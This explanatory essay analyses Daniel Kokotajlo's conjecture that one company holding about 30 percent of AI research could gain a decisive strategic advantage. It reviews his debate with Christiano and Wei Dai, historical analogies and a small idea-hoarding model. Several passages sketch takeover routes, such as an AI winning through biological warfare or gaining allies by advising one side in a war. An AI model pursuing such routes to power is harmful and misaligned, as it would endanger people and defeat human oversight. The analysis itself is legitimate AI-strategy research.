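# How large a share of AI research one company would need for a decisive advantage

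## What the question asks

In January 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts how advanced AI might arrive, wrote that "30% of the strategically relevant research happening in a single corporation" at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness in research to far beyond it. A decisive strategic advantage is, roughly, the ability to take over the world. The claim appears near the end of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), in which Kokotajlo revisited his argument from *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) and found a mistake in it. He offered the figure as a conjecture and gave no calculation or reason for choosing 30% rather than 15% or 60%.

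The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the worry behind the number earlier, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that it alone would decide how the future goes. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his answer. A project reaches that position if its lead over the others is big enough, and a faster takeoff makes for a bigger lead. If AI went from mediocre to superhuman in a week, the project that got there first might have no serious rivals during the few days that mattered. A takeoff of several years would make dominance harder, because rivals would have time to copy, hire, buy and steal. Kokotajlo's conjecture concerns this slower kind of takeoff. If he is right, a company could come to dominate without ever doing most of the world's research.

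### Three firms and one year of research

An invented example explains most of the terms. Three AI firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, start the year with the same knowledge. Over the year, the world makes 100 discoveries that affect who could prevail over whom, most importantly discoveries that make AI more capable. "Strategically relevant research" means research that produces such discoveries. The example assumes, unrealistically, that all 100 matter equally.

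| | Discoveries made | Kept or published | New ideas available at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 | kept | 100 |
| Birch | 20 | published | 70 |
| Cedar | 10 | published | 70 |
| Everyone else | 40 | published | 70 |

An organisation's research share is the fraction of all strategically relevant research progress in the period that happened inside it. Alder's is 30 percent. Alder is hoarding, which means keeping its discoveries for its own use, so rivals must steal them or find them independently. It can use its own 30 ideas and the 70 public ones, while Birch has only the 70, so Alder's lead in ideas is 30.

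Alder's lead can also be measured in time, as how long Birch would need to reach the point where Alder is now. Birch gains 70 ideas a year, so it would need about five months to make up the 30-idea gap. If the whole world were discovering things ten times faster, the same gap would take Birch about sixteen days.

Now an engineer leaves Alder for Birch and takes ten of the hoarded ideas with her, which cuts Alder's lead over Birch to 20. This is an example of diffusion, the spread of discoveries and capabilities from one organisation to another by any route, including published papers, products that rivals can take apart, new hires and theft. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, thinks new technology normally diffuses. He argued that a small group usually sells or leases what it has invented, because a technology is worth more the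 more widely people can use it. Alder therefore loses sales by hoarding its ideas.

Whether Alder's lead in ideas grows the following year depends partly on the returns to ideas, meaning how much faster discovery gets as the stock of ideas grows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the flow of new discoveries rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent and the research workforce stays the same. If all three firms began with 1,000 ideas, Alder now has 1,100 and Birch 1,070 (leaving the engineer aside), a difference of 2.8 percent. With an elasticity of 1, Alder's researchers would work 2.8 percent faster than an equal number at Birch. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would work about 1.4 percent faster, and Birch could cancel that lead with a few good hires.

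In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1. But AI has an additional feedback loop, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can then do research themselves. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, the strength of this loop is added to the ordinary returns to ideas, and progress becomes self-sustaining once the sum passes 1.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". A company could have such an advantage and never use it. Whether a company has it also depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Judging whether Alder has the advantage therefore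 requires knowing what its opponents have discovered as well as what Alder has.

### From a share to a lead, and from a lead to power

Kokotajlo's sentence goes directly from a share of research to world domination, which takes two inferences. The first is that the share would produce a lead that grows, or at least lasts. The second is that a lead in research would give the company power over everyone else, including governments.

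*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the view that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will dominate, and separates the claim that its lead would last from the claim that the lead would give it power. In this view, the lead would last because AI would do AI research, with each improvement speeding up the next, so even a small head start would widen until nobody could close it. The leader would gain power by building things such as missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or very large swarms of coordinated drones. Evidence about research productivity helps in judging whether the lead would last, but is almost no help in judging whether the missile defences would work.

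Either inference can fail while the other holds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt both. They argue that a lead might not last because well-resourced states can probably steal a company's models at present levels of security, and a state afraid of falling behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. They question the step from a lead to power by comparing AI progress to a ladder of capability levels. A developer at level 30 might well dominate rivals stuck at level 15, but it does not follow that there is any level at which a developer dominates rivals one level below. The conjecture does not specify how many levels ahead 30 percent of the research would put a company.

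Alder faces a further difficulty because, unlike a state, it has no military. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how a modest lead could turn into a decisive one, but its example is a state with a lead in military research or operations. In the discussion under Grace's guide, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start seizing other people's. Kokotajlo had a different route in mind, in which the corporation gets control of a government and never has to fight one.

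Someone who accepts the conjecture also has to be quite confident in both inferences, because their probabilities multiply. Kokotajlo wrote "probably", which presumably means better than even odds. Suppose a 30 percent share gives a 70 percent chance of a sufficient lead, and such a lead gives a 70 percent chance of decisive power. The chance of both is then 49 percent, which is too low for "probably".

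### What the 30 percent is a percentage of

A company's share of AI research depends on which research is counted. Chan and colleagues divide the advances behind AI progress into software (the data, algorithms, code and processes used to build AI systems) and hardware (better and more plentiful chips). They focus on software because a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software in a self-reinforcing way without needing more chips, would take place largely inside the companies that build the models. If that process decides who gains a decisive advantage, most of the research that matters is software research, and a leading AI company's share of it could be large.

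An AI company's share is smaller if the total includes hardware research, because much of that work is done elsewhere. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Research on missiles, drones and submarines is also strategically relevant in the ordinary sense, and AI companies do little of it. If Alder makes 30 of the 100 discoveries in AI software and none of another 100 in chips and weapons, its share falls from 30 to 15 percent.

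There is a further choice between counting what goes into research and counting what comes out. Kokotajlo's own wording wavers. One sentence has 30 percent of the relevant "research progress" taking place in a single corporation, which sounds like discoveries, and the next has 30 percent of the research "happening" there, which could as easily mean people and computers at work. The two can come apart a long way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological growth across the whole economy with the formula

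growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is the number of researchers, A the level of technology already reached, and α a constant. The exponent λ is set at three quarters, so doubling the researchers raises the growth rate by about 68 percent. Extra researchers duplicate one another's work, or queue up behind tasks that have to come first.

That exponent may not apply to single firms, but suppose it does, and that one firm has 30 percent of the world's researchers while seven rivals have 10 percent each. If no firm repeats another's work, the big firm makes just under 25 percent of the discoveries. But rivals that keep their results secret will repeat one another's work, which may push the big firm's share of distinct discoveries back up.

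Even the inputs to AI research have become hard to count, because headcount is no longer a fair guide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026, so two laboratories with equal staff could be putting very different amounts of work into research. A workday of agent effort also may not be worth a workday of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a combination of human labour, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend on the last of these, and they ask companies to report what share of technical advances AI produces.

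Outsiders mostly have to guess from indirect signals. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the American research organisation RAND, consider this far less reliable than monitoring by the laboratories themselves.

The conjecture depends on discoveries, because a company can keep its ideas from rivals and accumulate them into a lead. Staff and chips matter as means of making discoveries. Computing power is the easiest thing to observe from outside, so it is often used as a proxy for research. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The proxy is rough because companies also use the same chips to serve customers.

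The remaining choice is whether the total covers the leading laboratories' research or the whole world's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI's share of the five developers' computing power would then be at least 20 to 30 percent, which roughly meets Kokotajlo's threshold, while its share of the world's falls well short.

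His sentence does not limit whose research counts, so the natural reading is 30 percent of the world's AI research, which is also the hardest version to reach. A laboratory's share among its closest competitors will nearly always overstate its share of the world total, because it leaves out universities, smaller companies and state programmes.

### Why the share at the start may not last

Kokotajlo's figure applies to the start of the takeoff, and a company's share can change a lot in a year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest AI companies together hold 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their stock every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. At those rates, a single firm that starts with 30 percent has 40 percent a year later. If it only doubles its stock while the world's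 triples, its share falls to 20 percent. Quadrupling is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year.

Companies can also redirect what they already have. In a July 2026 announcement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If such a shift makes one company's researchers much more productive before its rivals follow, its share of discoveries rises without new staff or chips, then falls back as the method spreads.

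The total amount of relevant research can change, because which research counts as relevant depends on what turns out to matter. In the discussion of Grace's guide, Christiano raised an extreme case in which AI research quickly goes from a small part of what the world values to nearly all of it. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could then end up with 90 percent. He thought this was not too likely, and less likely the better people anticipated it.

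The beginning has no agreed date either. One possible marker is when AI progress starts to accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for this to happen, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

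## The 2019 argument that a lead of months could be enough

Kokotajlo wrote his 2019 essay against the view that gradual progress in AI would stop any one project from getting far ahead. Bostrom's book had given that view some support, since he expected several projects to go through a slow takeoff at the same time. Bostrom compared the United States and the Soviet Union in six military and space technologies, including the atomic bomb, the first satellites and the intercontinental missile, and found gaps of about one month to 60 months. Grace's guide puts the usual lag at a few months to a few years. A lead of that length is ample in a takeoff lasting a week but looks very small in one lasting a decade.

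But Bostrom also saw that a follower could start before the leader finished and still lose decisively. Suppose AI takes a year to go from human level to far beyond it, and the second project starts six months after the first. Progress is slow for the first nine months because people still do most of the work of improving the system. In the last three months the AI does most of it, and progress is very fast. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach the fast stage until month 15, even though the two projects overlapped for half a year.

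In his note for Grace's guide, Christiano argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage is enormous. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Such a team would do work worth $10 trillion a year, still a modest fraction of what the world produces. He added in the discussion that a team 1,000 times more productive would be smaller than the world's militaries.

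One commenter there objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world to defeat it. Kaj Sotala made a similar point in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). An AI that was good enough at biological warfare to beat human defences, and moderately good at logistics and production, might win without being far ahead in anything else. The example fits an AI better than a company, though, because a company's staff would be vulnerable to the same disease.

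More broadly, Christiano expected AI to change the world gradually before changing it suddenly. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected it to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. He reasoned partly that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and if so, no project will ever be the only one with useful AI.

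Kokotajlo accepted all this for the sake of argument. He took over a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and argued that there was still at least a 30 percent chance of one project, or one AI, being able to take over the world. (That 30 percent is a probability. The 30 percent in his 2021 conjecture is a share of research, and neither figure comes from the other.)

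### From thirty years to a few months

The argument begins with Kokotajlo imagining that countries could be rated by their ability to make war, much as chess players are rated. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier.

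His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. In a fight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer ones would be limited only by how much ammunition they carried. He also pointed to colonialism, saying that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

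The next step is to divide the length of a decisive lead by the speedup in progress. If a thirty-year lead was decisive in the industrial era and progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead should be decisive. If progress becomes a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough.

The people Kokotajlo was arguing with thought a company would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get that far ahead. He answered that hoarding can give a company the most ideas even if it makes only a minority of the discoveries, as it did for Alder in the earlier example. He inferred that the hoarder's lead would keep growing, but later realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

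Hoarding works only if the secrets don't leak and the money lasts. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with the research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year. He saw no reason for investors to become less patient, so a leading project might run on investors' money for five years or so.

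He then described a scenario in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. One of them is a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. By then, he wrote, six months is like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution.

His arithmetic doesn't fit his assumption that progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as before. At those speeds, six months is worth 5 to 50 years of progress at the old speed, not 15 to 150, which would require a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. A six-month lead reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast, and even a one-year lead needs a speed-up of 30 times. At the slow end of his range, the company needs a three-year lead, much longer than the one in his story. So a lead of months could be enough, but only in the faster part of his range.

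Another difficulty is that the division assumes everything speeds up together. One commenter noted that the historical examples involve countries that were ahead in everything, whereas an AI company would be ahead in one thing. An aircraft manufacturer sent thirty years into the past might not be able to build its aircraft, because it would lack the materials it buys from other companies. The AI company or its government would also need time to put the new technology to use, and rivals could steal it in the meantime. The commenter thought the argument still held because AI has more uses than most technologies. I think it is weaker for short leads. If a drone factory takes a year to build, a four-month lead would end before the factory produced any drones, unless AI sped up construction as well.

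### Would the Germany of 1939 have conquered the world of 1910?

The figures of three years and 0.3 years both come from dividing thirty years, so the argument depends heavily on whether a thirty-year lead would have been decisive. A commenter called ryan_b argued that Germany would lose in Kokotajlo's own example. If Germany were moved from 1939 to 1910, its ability to make war would collapse almost at once, because it would lose the trade it depended on. Until 1941 the Soviet Union sold Germany goods that Czarist Russia could not have supplied. Germany also began the war without enough stored fuel and munitions to finish it, and European industry in 1910 could not have made up the difference in quantity or quality. In this scenario, Germany would overrun Europe as fast as its tanks could advance, but then run out of fuel for them.

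Kokotajlo replied that Germany would overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, and then use the industry there. Failing that, he said, it could reorganise its own economy in a year or two and then conquer the world. When ryan_b pressed him on fuel, he conceded that he might be wrong and called himself an armchair general.

The history of the Second World War supports ryan_b on fuel. *The Wages of Destruction*, Adam Tooze's history of the Nazi economy, describes Romania's oilfields as Germany's only source of imported petrol and its chief vulnerability at the start of 1944. By then Germany had held most of western Europe for over three years, but its conquests there had not solved the fuel problem. Romania also had oil wells in 1910, but they produced far less. Another comment in the discussion noted that by the First World War, guns and railways differed so much between armies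 that an invader could no longer simply use what it captured. The time travellers' army, thirty years ahead of everyone else's, would find almost nothing that fitted its equipment.

Kokotajlo's fallback argument, that Germany could have spent a year or two reorganising, is harder to dismiss. Germany in 1939 had plenty of coal and already knew how to make fuel from it, so perhaps it would have won in the end. But it would then have needed both a thirty-year lead in technology and enough undisturbed time to build the industry behind it. Similarly, an AI company thirty years ahead in software would still have to buy its chips and electricity from someone else.

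Kokotajlo's warship example has the same problem. One commenter remarked that shipyards mattered more than designs. A better design had never seemed to give a navy much lasting advantage, because every country with good shipyards switched to the new type and the race started again from scratch.

ryan_b also brought up Afghanistan, where the United States invaded a country whose serious weapons mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989. The gap in technology was close to the thirty years Kokotajlo had in mind, and the invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about the case but wasn't sure what followed from it. It isn't a clean counterexample, because the United States used only a small part of the force it had. It does suggest that winning battles easily is some way short of "complete world domination".

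Another commenter observed that Kokotajlo had derived the thirty-year figure from countries that already made up a substantial part of the world, and then applied it to AI projects that did not. In 2019, a project spending a billion dollars a year was about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy. It would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest of the world, and those doublings would make up most of its rise.

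Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to who can conquer whom. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled it three years later, and Francisco Pizarro did the same in Peru. Commenters on Grace's guide had already argued over these conquests. European diseases killed many of the defenders, and large numbers of local people joined the Spanish side, hoping to end up better off. Kokotajlo replied there that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. That is a fair point about how a small force might win, but it also makes the Spanish conquests weaker evidence for what a technological lead can achieve by itself, because we can't tell how Cortés would have fared without the allies and the smallpox.

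### Why a hoarder might fall behind

Christiano's main objection was economic. A company lets others use its inventions because they pay, and it spends the money on making more. If the leader refuses to sell, it has less money than an ordinary competitor and soon has fewer inventions too.

Christiano had three disagreements with Kokotajlo's model, and thought any one of them would be enough for his objection to hold. In the model, a project can use its own private ideas and everybody's public ones. Christiano replied that real companies also make heavy use of other companies' private ideas by paying for them, so a company that hoards its ideas needs something to sell if it wants to keep up. Even if every idea were public, companies would still have to buy computers and energy, and those with the most to sell could buy the most. AI projects in 2019 could ignore the need to trade because they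 made little that anyone wanted. Once the technology became very valuable, he argued, the projects that traded would be "radically faster" than those that kept it in house.

The remaining disagreement was about where progress comes from. Kokotajlo thought AI research depended mainly on rare, clever people talking to one another. Christiano thought it depended more on computing power, energy, data and other software, and that these would matter even more as AI became a bigger part of the economy. He granted that if a few brilliant people were responsible for most of the progress, a sufficiently well-coordinated cartel of them could have a decisive advantage.

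Kokotajlo asked whether computing power might produce the same result, since one project would have more of it than any other. Christiano replied that a project with more computing power than all its rivals together would account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he would call a project that size a "coalition of states". A project that only had more than any single rival would have a decisive advantage only if there were huge gains from concentrating computers in one project. But if the gains were that large, it would be very strange for the market to have left most of the world's computers spread among smaller users.

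Kokotajlo argued that, leaving aside leaks, spying and imperfect markets, selling helps a company grow faster until it is already a large fraction of the world. He doubted that a company could achieve world domination by selling products, however good they were, because at some point a government would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

A small example helps show what the disagreement depends on. Two companies, Alder and Birch, each start with $10 billion a year for research. Alder hoards its AI and relies on investors' money, which grows by half each year. Birch sells its AI, and its budget triples each year. Suppose, in Alder's favor, that its methods yield two discoveries for every billion dollars it spends, while Birch's yield one. Both companies keep their methods secret, and neither repeats the other's work.

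| Year | Alder's budget ($ billion) | Birch's budget ($ billion) | Alder's discoveries | Birch's discoveries | Alder's lead in ideas at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 90 | 45 | 90 | −35 |

Alder stays ahead for two years, but Birch passes it less than three months into the third. Doubling Alder's research productivity only delays the point at which Birch overtakes it.

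Either of two changes reverses the result. If Alder's backers are rich enough to triple its budget every year too, its lead after three years is 130 ideas. If Alder can instead copy whatever Birch discovers, because selling a product reveals how it works, Alder has all of Birch's ideas plus its own. Birch can then never pass it, and Alder leads by 95 ideas after three years even on its smaller budget. Christiano's objection therefore depends on hoarders raising money more slowly than sellers, and on sellers being able to keep their secrets.

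### Who would pay for the hoarding

Kokotajlo first replied that the objection holds only in the long run. Projects can run for years on money from investors or a wealthy parent company, and he expected investors to invest heavily in a company that seemed to be a few years from human-level AI.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI strategy, doubted that this would work in the kind of takeoff Kokotajlo was assuming. He argued that if AI research were making the economy grow that fast, at least a tenth of world output would probably go into it, and even Google couldn't keep up without making some short-term profits. Kokotajlo largely conceded, agreeing that in such a boom the people rich enough to fund the leading research one year would be very poor compared with those funding it the next.

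One of his two other suggestions was that AI research might speed up well before the wider economy did, just as several years of progress in deep learning had barely changed the economy by 2019. Wei Dai thought this was possible if progress depended mostly on insight and the leading projects were farsighted enough to give up short-term profits, but he didn't believe they would be that farsighted.

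The other suggestion was government funding. A state could tax the whole booming economy and spend the revenue on a project that published nothing and sold nothing. The project's budget would then grow with the economy. In the example, Alder then grows at the same rate as Birch, and Alder wins. This is Kokotajlo's best answer on funding, but it requires the hoarder to have a state's backing, and his claim had also covered companies.

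### Selling access and keeping the method

In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), written partly as a reply to Kokotajlo, Wei Dai also suggested a way for a company to do without such a backer. It could pay for its research by selling AI services and keep the technology to itself, much as Google earns money from its search engine without telling anyone how the ranking works. He called this the "search engine" model of AI development.

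*Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* describes two ways this could end in a decisive advantage. The company might get so far ahead, both technologically and in what it owns, that it could defeat everyone else in open war. Alternatively, it might already be doing a large part of the world's thinking on its customers' behalf, and one day use all those services for its own ends. In the second case, the company's power comes from its customers' dependence, so every sale adds to it. The paper also includes the odd possibility, inspired by a comment from ryan_b, that several companies could be in this position at once if many other AI services depended on each of them.

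By 2026 there was good evidence that a company can sell its AI technology while hoarding it. Anthropic's models are closed, so customers pay to use them but don't receive the files needed to run them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current rate of sales extended over a full year, at more than $65 billion in August. It credits much of the growth to coding and to agentic tasks, in which the model carries out many steps by itself. In 2019 Kokotajlo's example of a leading AI project was one that lost a billion dollars a year.

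This supports Christiano's objection more than it supports Kokotajlo's original hoarding scenario. A company that refused to sell anything would give up tens of billions of dollars in income and would have to find investors willing to replace it every year. But Christiano's objection was also supposed to show that hoarding is self-defeating, and it has much less force against a company that sells access and hides its methods. Such a company earns money from sales and still keeps most of the secrets a hoarder would. It does give up some income if it reserves its best model for internal use, because customers would have paid for that one too.

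However, even AI companies with a lot to sell have continued to depend on patient investors, the subject of Kokotajlo's claim about money. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* names research costs as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable.

Keeping a model closed doesn't stop all of a company's advances from spreading either. Cloutier and colleagues judged two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the same tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow. The rivals may have worked out the advances themselves or acquired them through the usual routes of diffusion. Epoch AI also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success convinces others that something can be done, and they put a lot of effort into doing it. Selling a product shows rivals that it can be built, even if the company keeps its methods secret.

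### Could the others gang up on the leader?

Kokotajlo's opponents also argued that the projects behind a leader could pool their research to stop it from pulling away. He thought this would be hard to organise, and pointed out that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could join forces against the strongest but don't normally do so.

He also replied that a coalition trying to stop the leader would have to keep its discoveries secret, or the leader would use them along with its own. One company can keep a trade secret from the rest of the economy with some difficulty, but the reverse is much harder because, among so many people and firms, somebody will leak the secret or sell it. A coalition strong enough to prevent every leak would also be strong enough to shut the company down, so it wouldn't need to outdo the company's research.

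Christiano asked why spying should work in only one direction. If the leader can't easily spy on everyone else, it is just like any other company that develops technology in private and charges for its use, except that it refuses to sell and so has less money.

Kokotajlo seems right that a coalition of half the world would leak secrets. But Christiano's objection requires only a few rival companies that keep secrets about as well as the leader and sell to one another and to everybody else. Birch was able to overtake Alder on its own by keeping its methods private and having more customers.

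### Where the two agreed

Christiano and Kokotajlo ended the exchange closer than they began. Christiano wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. He expected this sort of thing to happen over shorter and shorter periods if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo thought a decisive advantage was significantly more likely if a state was involved than if a private company acted alone.

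They still disagreed about whether a company could gain a decisive advantage. Christiano thought a major state could win by growing a little faster than the others, because it is already a large part of the world. A company would have to become that large first, and companies normally grow by trading, which also enriches their customers and suppliers. Kokotajlo still thought a company could do it, and said he would write a much better version of the essay.

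Companies have grown considerably since then. Anthropic's 2026 revenue of $65 billion is roughly 1/1,800 of world output, which is now somewhat over $110 trillion a year. It would have to double about eleven times to match world output, compared with seventeen times for the billion-dollar project of 2019. A later commenter on the essay thought it plausible that the revenue of a few AI and chip companies could grow fifty-fold while a typical company's only doubled, which would make their boards more powerful than any corporate board today. Fifty times Anthropic's 2026 revenue is $3.25 trillion a year, less than half of what the United States government spends.

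## The 30 percent conjecture and the model behind it

Kokotajlo never published the better version of his essay, because he found a mistake in the argument while working on it. He explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he also advised readers of the forum LessWrong not to choose the 2019 essay for their annual selection. As far as he could tell, none of the commenters who criticized the essay had noticed the mistake.

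He had mistakenly assumed that a company's lead in time grows whenever its stock of secret ideas does. If everyone starts making discoveries ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secret ideas to be a year ahead, so its lead can shrink even while its stock of secrets grows every year.

### Two cars on a motorway ramp

Kokotajlo compared two research projects to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they pick up speed, but the first car still reaches the motorway three seconds before the second. Similarly, when two equally good projects share nothing, the leader has more ideas and so discovers more, which increases its lead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

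He then supposed that the leading project produces only 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90 percent from public sources. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows only slightly, and because both soon move much faster, the second car covers that distance in far less time.

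For example, suppose Birch, one of the two invented companies from earlier, has 1,000 ideas and doubles that number every year. Alder, the other company, is no better at research but starts with 1,100 ideas.

| | Alder's lead if both companies hoard everything | Alder's lead if Birch gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 ideas, or 50 days | 100 ideas, or 50 days |
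| After 1 year | 200 ideas, or 50 days | 110 ideas, or 28 days |
| After 2 years | 400 ideas, or 50 days | 121 ideas, or 16 days |
| After 3 years | 800 ideas, or 50 days | 133 ideas, or 9 days |

In the right-hand column, both companies receive the same 900 public ideas in the first year. Birch adds 100 of its own and Alder adds 110, because each company's in-house discoveries equal 10 percent of its stock. Alder's lead in ideas keeps growing, but Birch now learns so fast that it can make up the difference in nine days.

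This undermined the 2019 argument, which required a lead of up to three years to survive the whole takeoff. Kokotajlo now thought that for a project making a small fraction of all progress, keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. The more widely a takeoff is distributed, the more this effect works against a decisive advantage, and he thought wide distribution was a big part of what makes a takeoff slow.

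### Why he still thought 30 percent would be enough

A takeoff can last several years without being widely distributed. Kokotajlo pointed out that progress might be concentrated in one corporation, in which case less of it would be shared. He also listed several things besides hoarding that lengthen a lead. A company that is ahead can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. It attracts talent and investment because people know it is ahead, and it may collect more data if its product has more users.

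He also thought secrets would be easier to keep than they were in the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to work and an entire economy to steal from. England tried to stop its new machinery from leaving the country, but people smuggled out the blueprints. In a takeoff, a single corporation could hold the secrets, and it would have to keep them for only a few years.

These are reasons to think that some share below 100 percent would be enough, but not that 30 percent would be. If Alder and Birch made 30 percent of their new ideas in-house instead of 10 percent, Alder's lead would still shrink, from 50 days to 14 over three years. To stay ahead, Alder has to keep making discoveries that Birch can't match, which means doing more research than Birch does.

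Kokotajlo wasn't fully satisfied with the correction. His model now implied that leads tend to disappear, but he read history as showing many sudden takeovers and an increasing concentration of power. One commenter supported his reading of history, noting that Britain had ruled the most populous empire ever and that the technologically advanced European countries together had dominated much of the world. Kokotajlo didn't resolve the conflict between his model and his reading of history.

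### The model as equations

Kokotajlo described his model only in words. In it, each project discovers ideas at a speed proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and it publishes or hoards each new idea. The equations that follow extend his model, but neither they nor the thresholds they give are his.

Suppose one company hoards everything and everyone else publishes everything. Let P be the number of public ideas and H the number in the leader's hoard, which is zero at the start. Let a be the leader's share of the world's research at the start, and b = 1 − a everyone else's. The leader can use P + H ideas and the others only P, so

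dH/dt = a(P + H)

dP/dt = bP.

The model measures time in periods, each long enough for the world's ideas to multiply by about 2.7 if everyone shared their results. If a company with 30 percent of the research keeps its results secret, public ideas only roughly double each period.

The number that matters is the size of the hoard relative to the public stock, x = H/P. The leader's discoveries raise x at a rate of a(1 + x), and the growth of public ideas lowers it at a rate of bx. Together they give

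dx/dt = a + (a − b)x.

If the leader does less than half of the research, a − b is negative and x stops growing when it reaches a/(b − a). For a 30 percent share, that is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The leader ends up with all the public ideas plus three quarters as many again, or 1.75 times as many as its rivals. At 10 percent it ends up with 1.13 times as many, and at 40 percent with three times as many. At 50 percent or more, the ratio grows without limit.

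The leader's share of new discoveries also rises, because the leader has more ideas to work with. A company that starts with 30 percent of the research ends up making 43 percent of the discoveries. Its share at the start of the takeoff can therefore understate how dominant it will become, even if it never hires another researcher.

Its lead in time also levels off. Rivals always need about 0.8 of a doubling of their own ideas to reach the leader's current position. Alder's lead in the table fell towards zero, but this leader keeps its lead because it always does more research than any single rival and the rivals withhold none of their ideas.

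When a company with less than a 50 percent share hoards its ideas to get ahead of others, it ends up with fewer ideas than it would have if everyone published. After five periods, the leader has about 55 times as many ideas as it started with. If it had published everything, it would have had 148 times as many, and so would everyone else.

The equations also treat the leader's share of the world's research capacity as constant. If Christiano is right that companies that hoard lose money relative to companies that sell, that share will fall. If it falls from 30 to 20 percent, the leader's advantage should shrink from 1.75 towards 1.33.

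### How much would the leader need?

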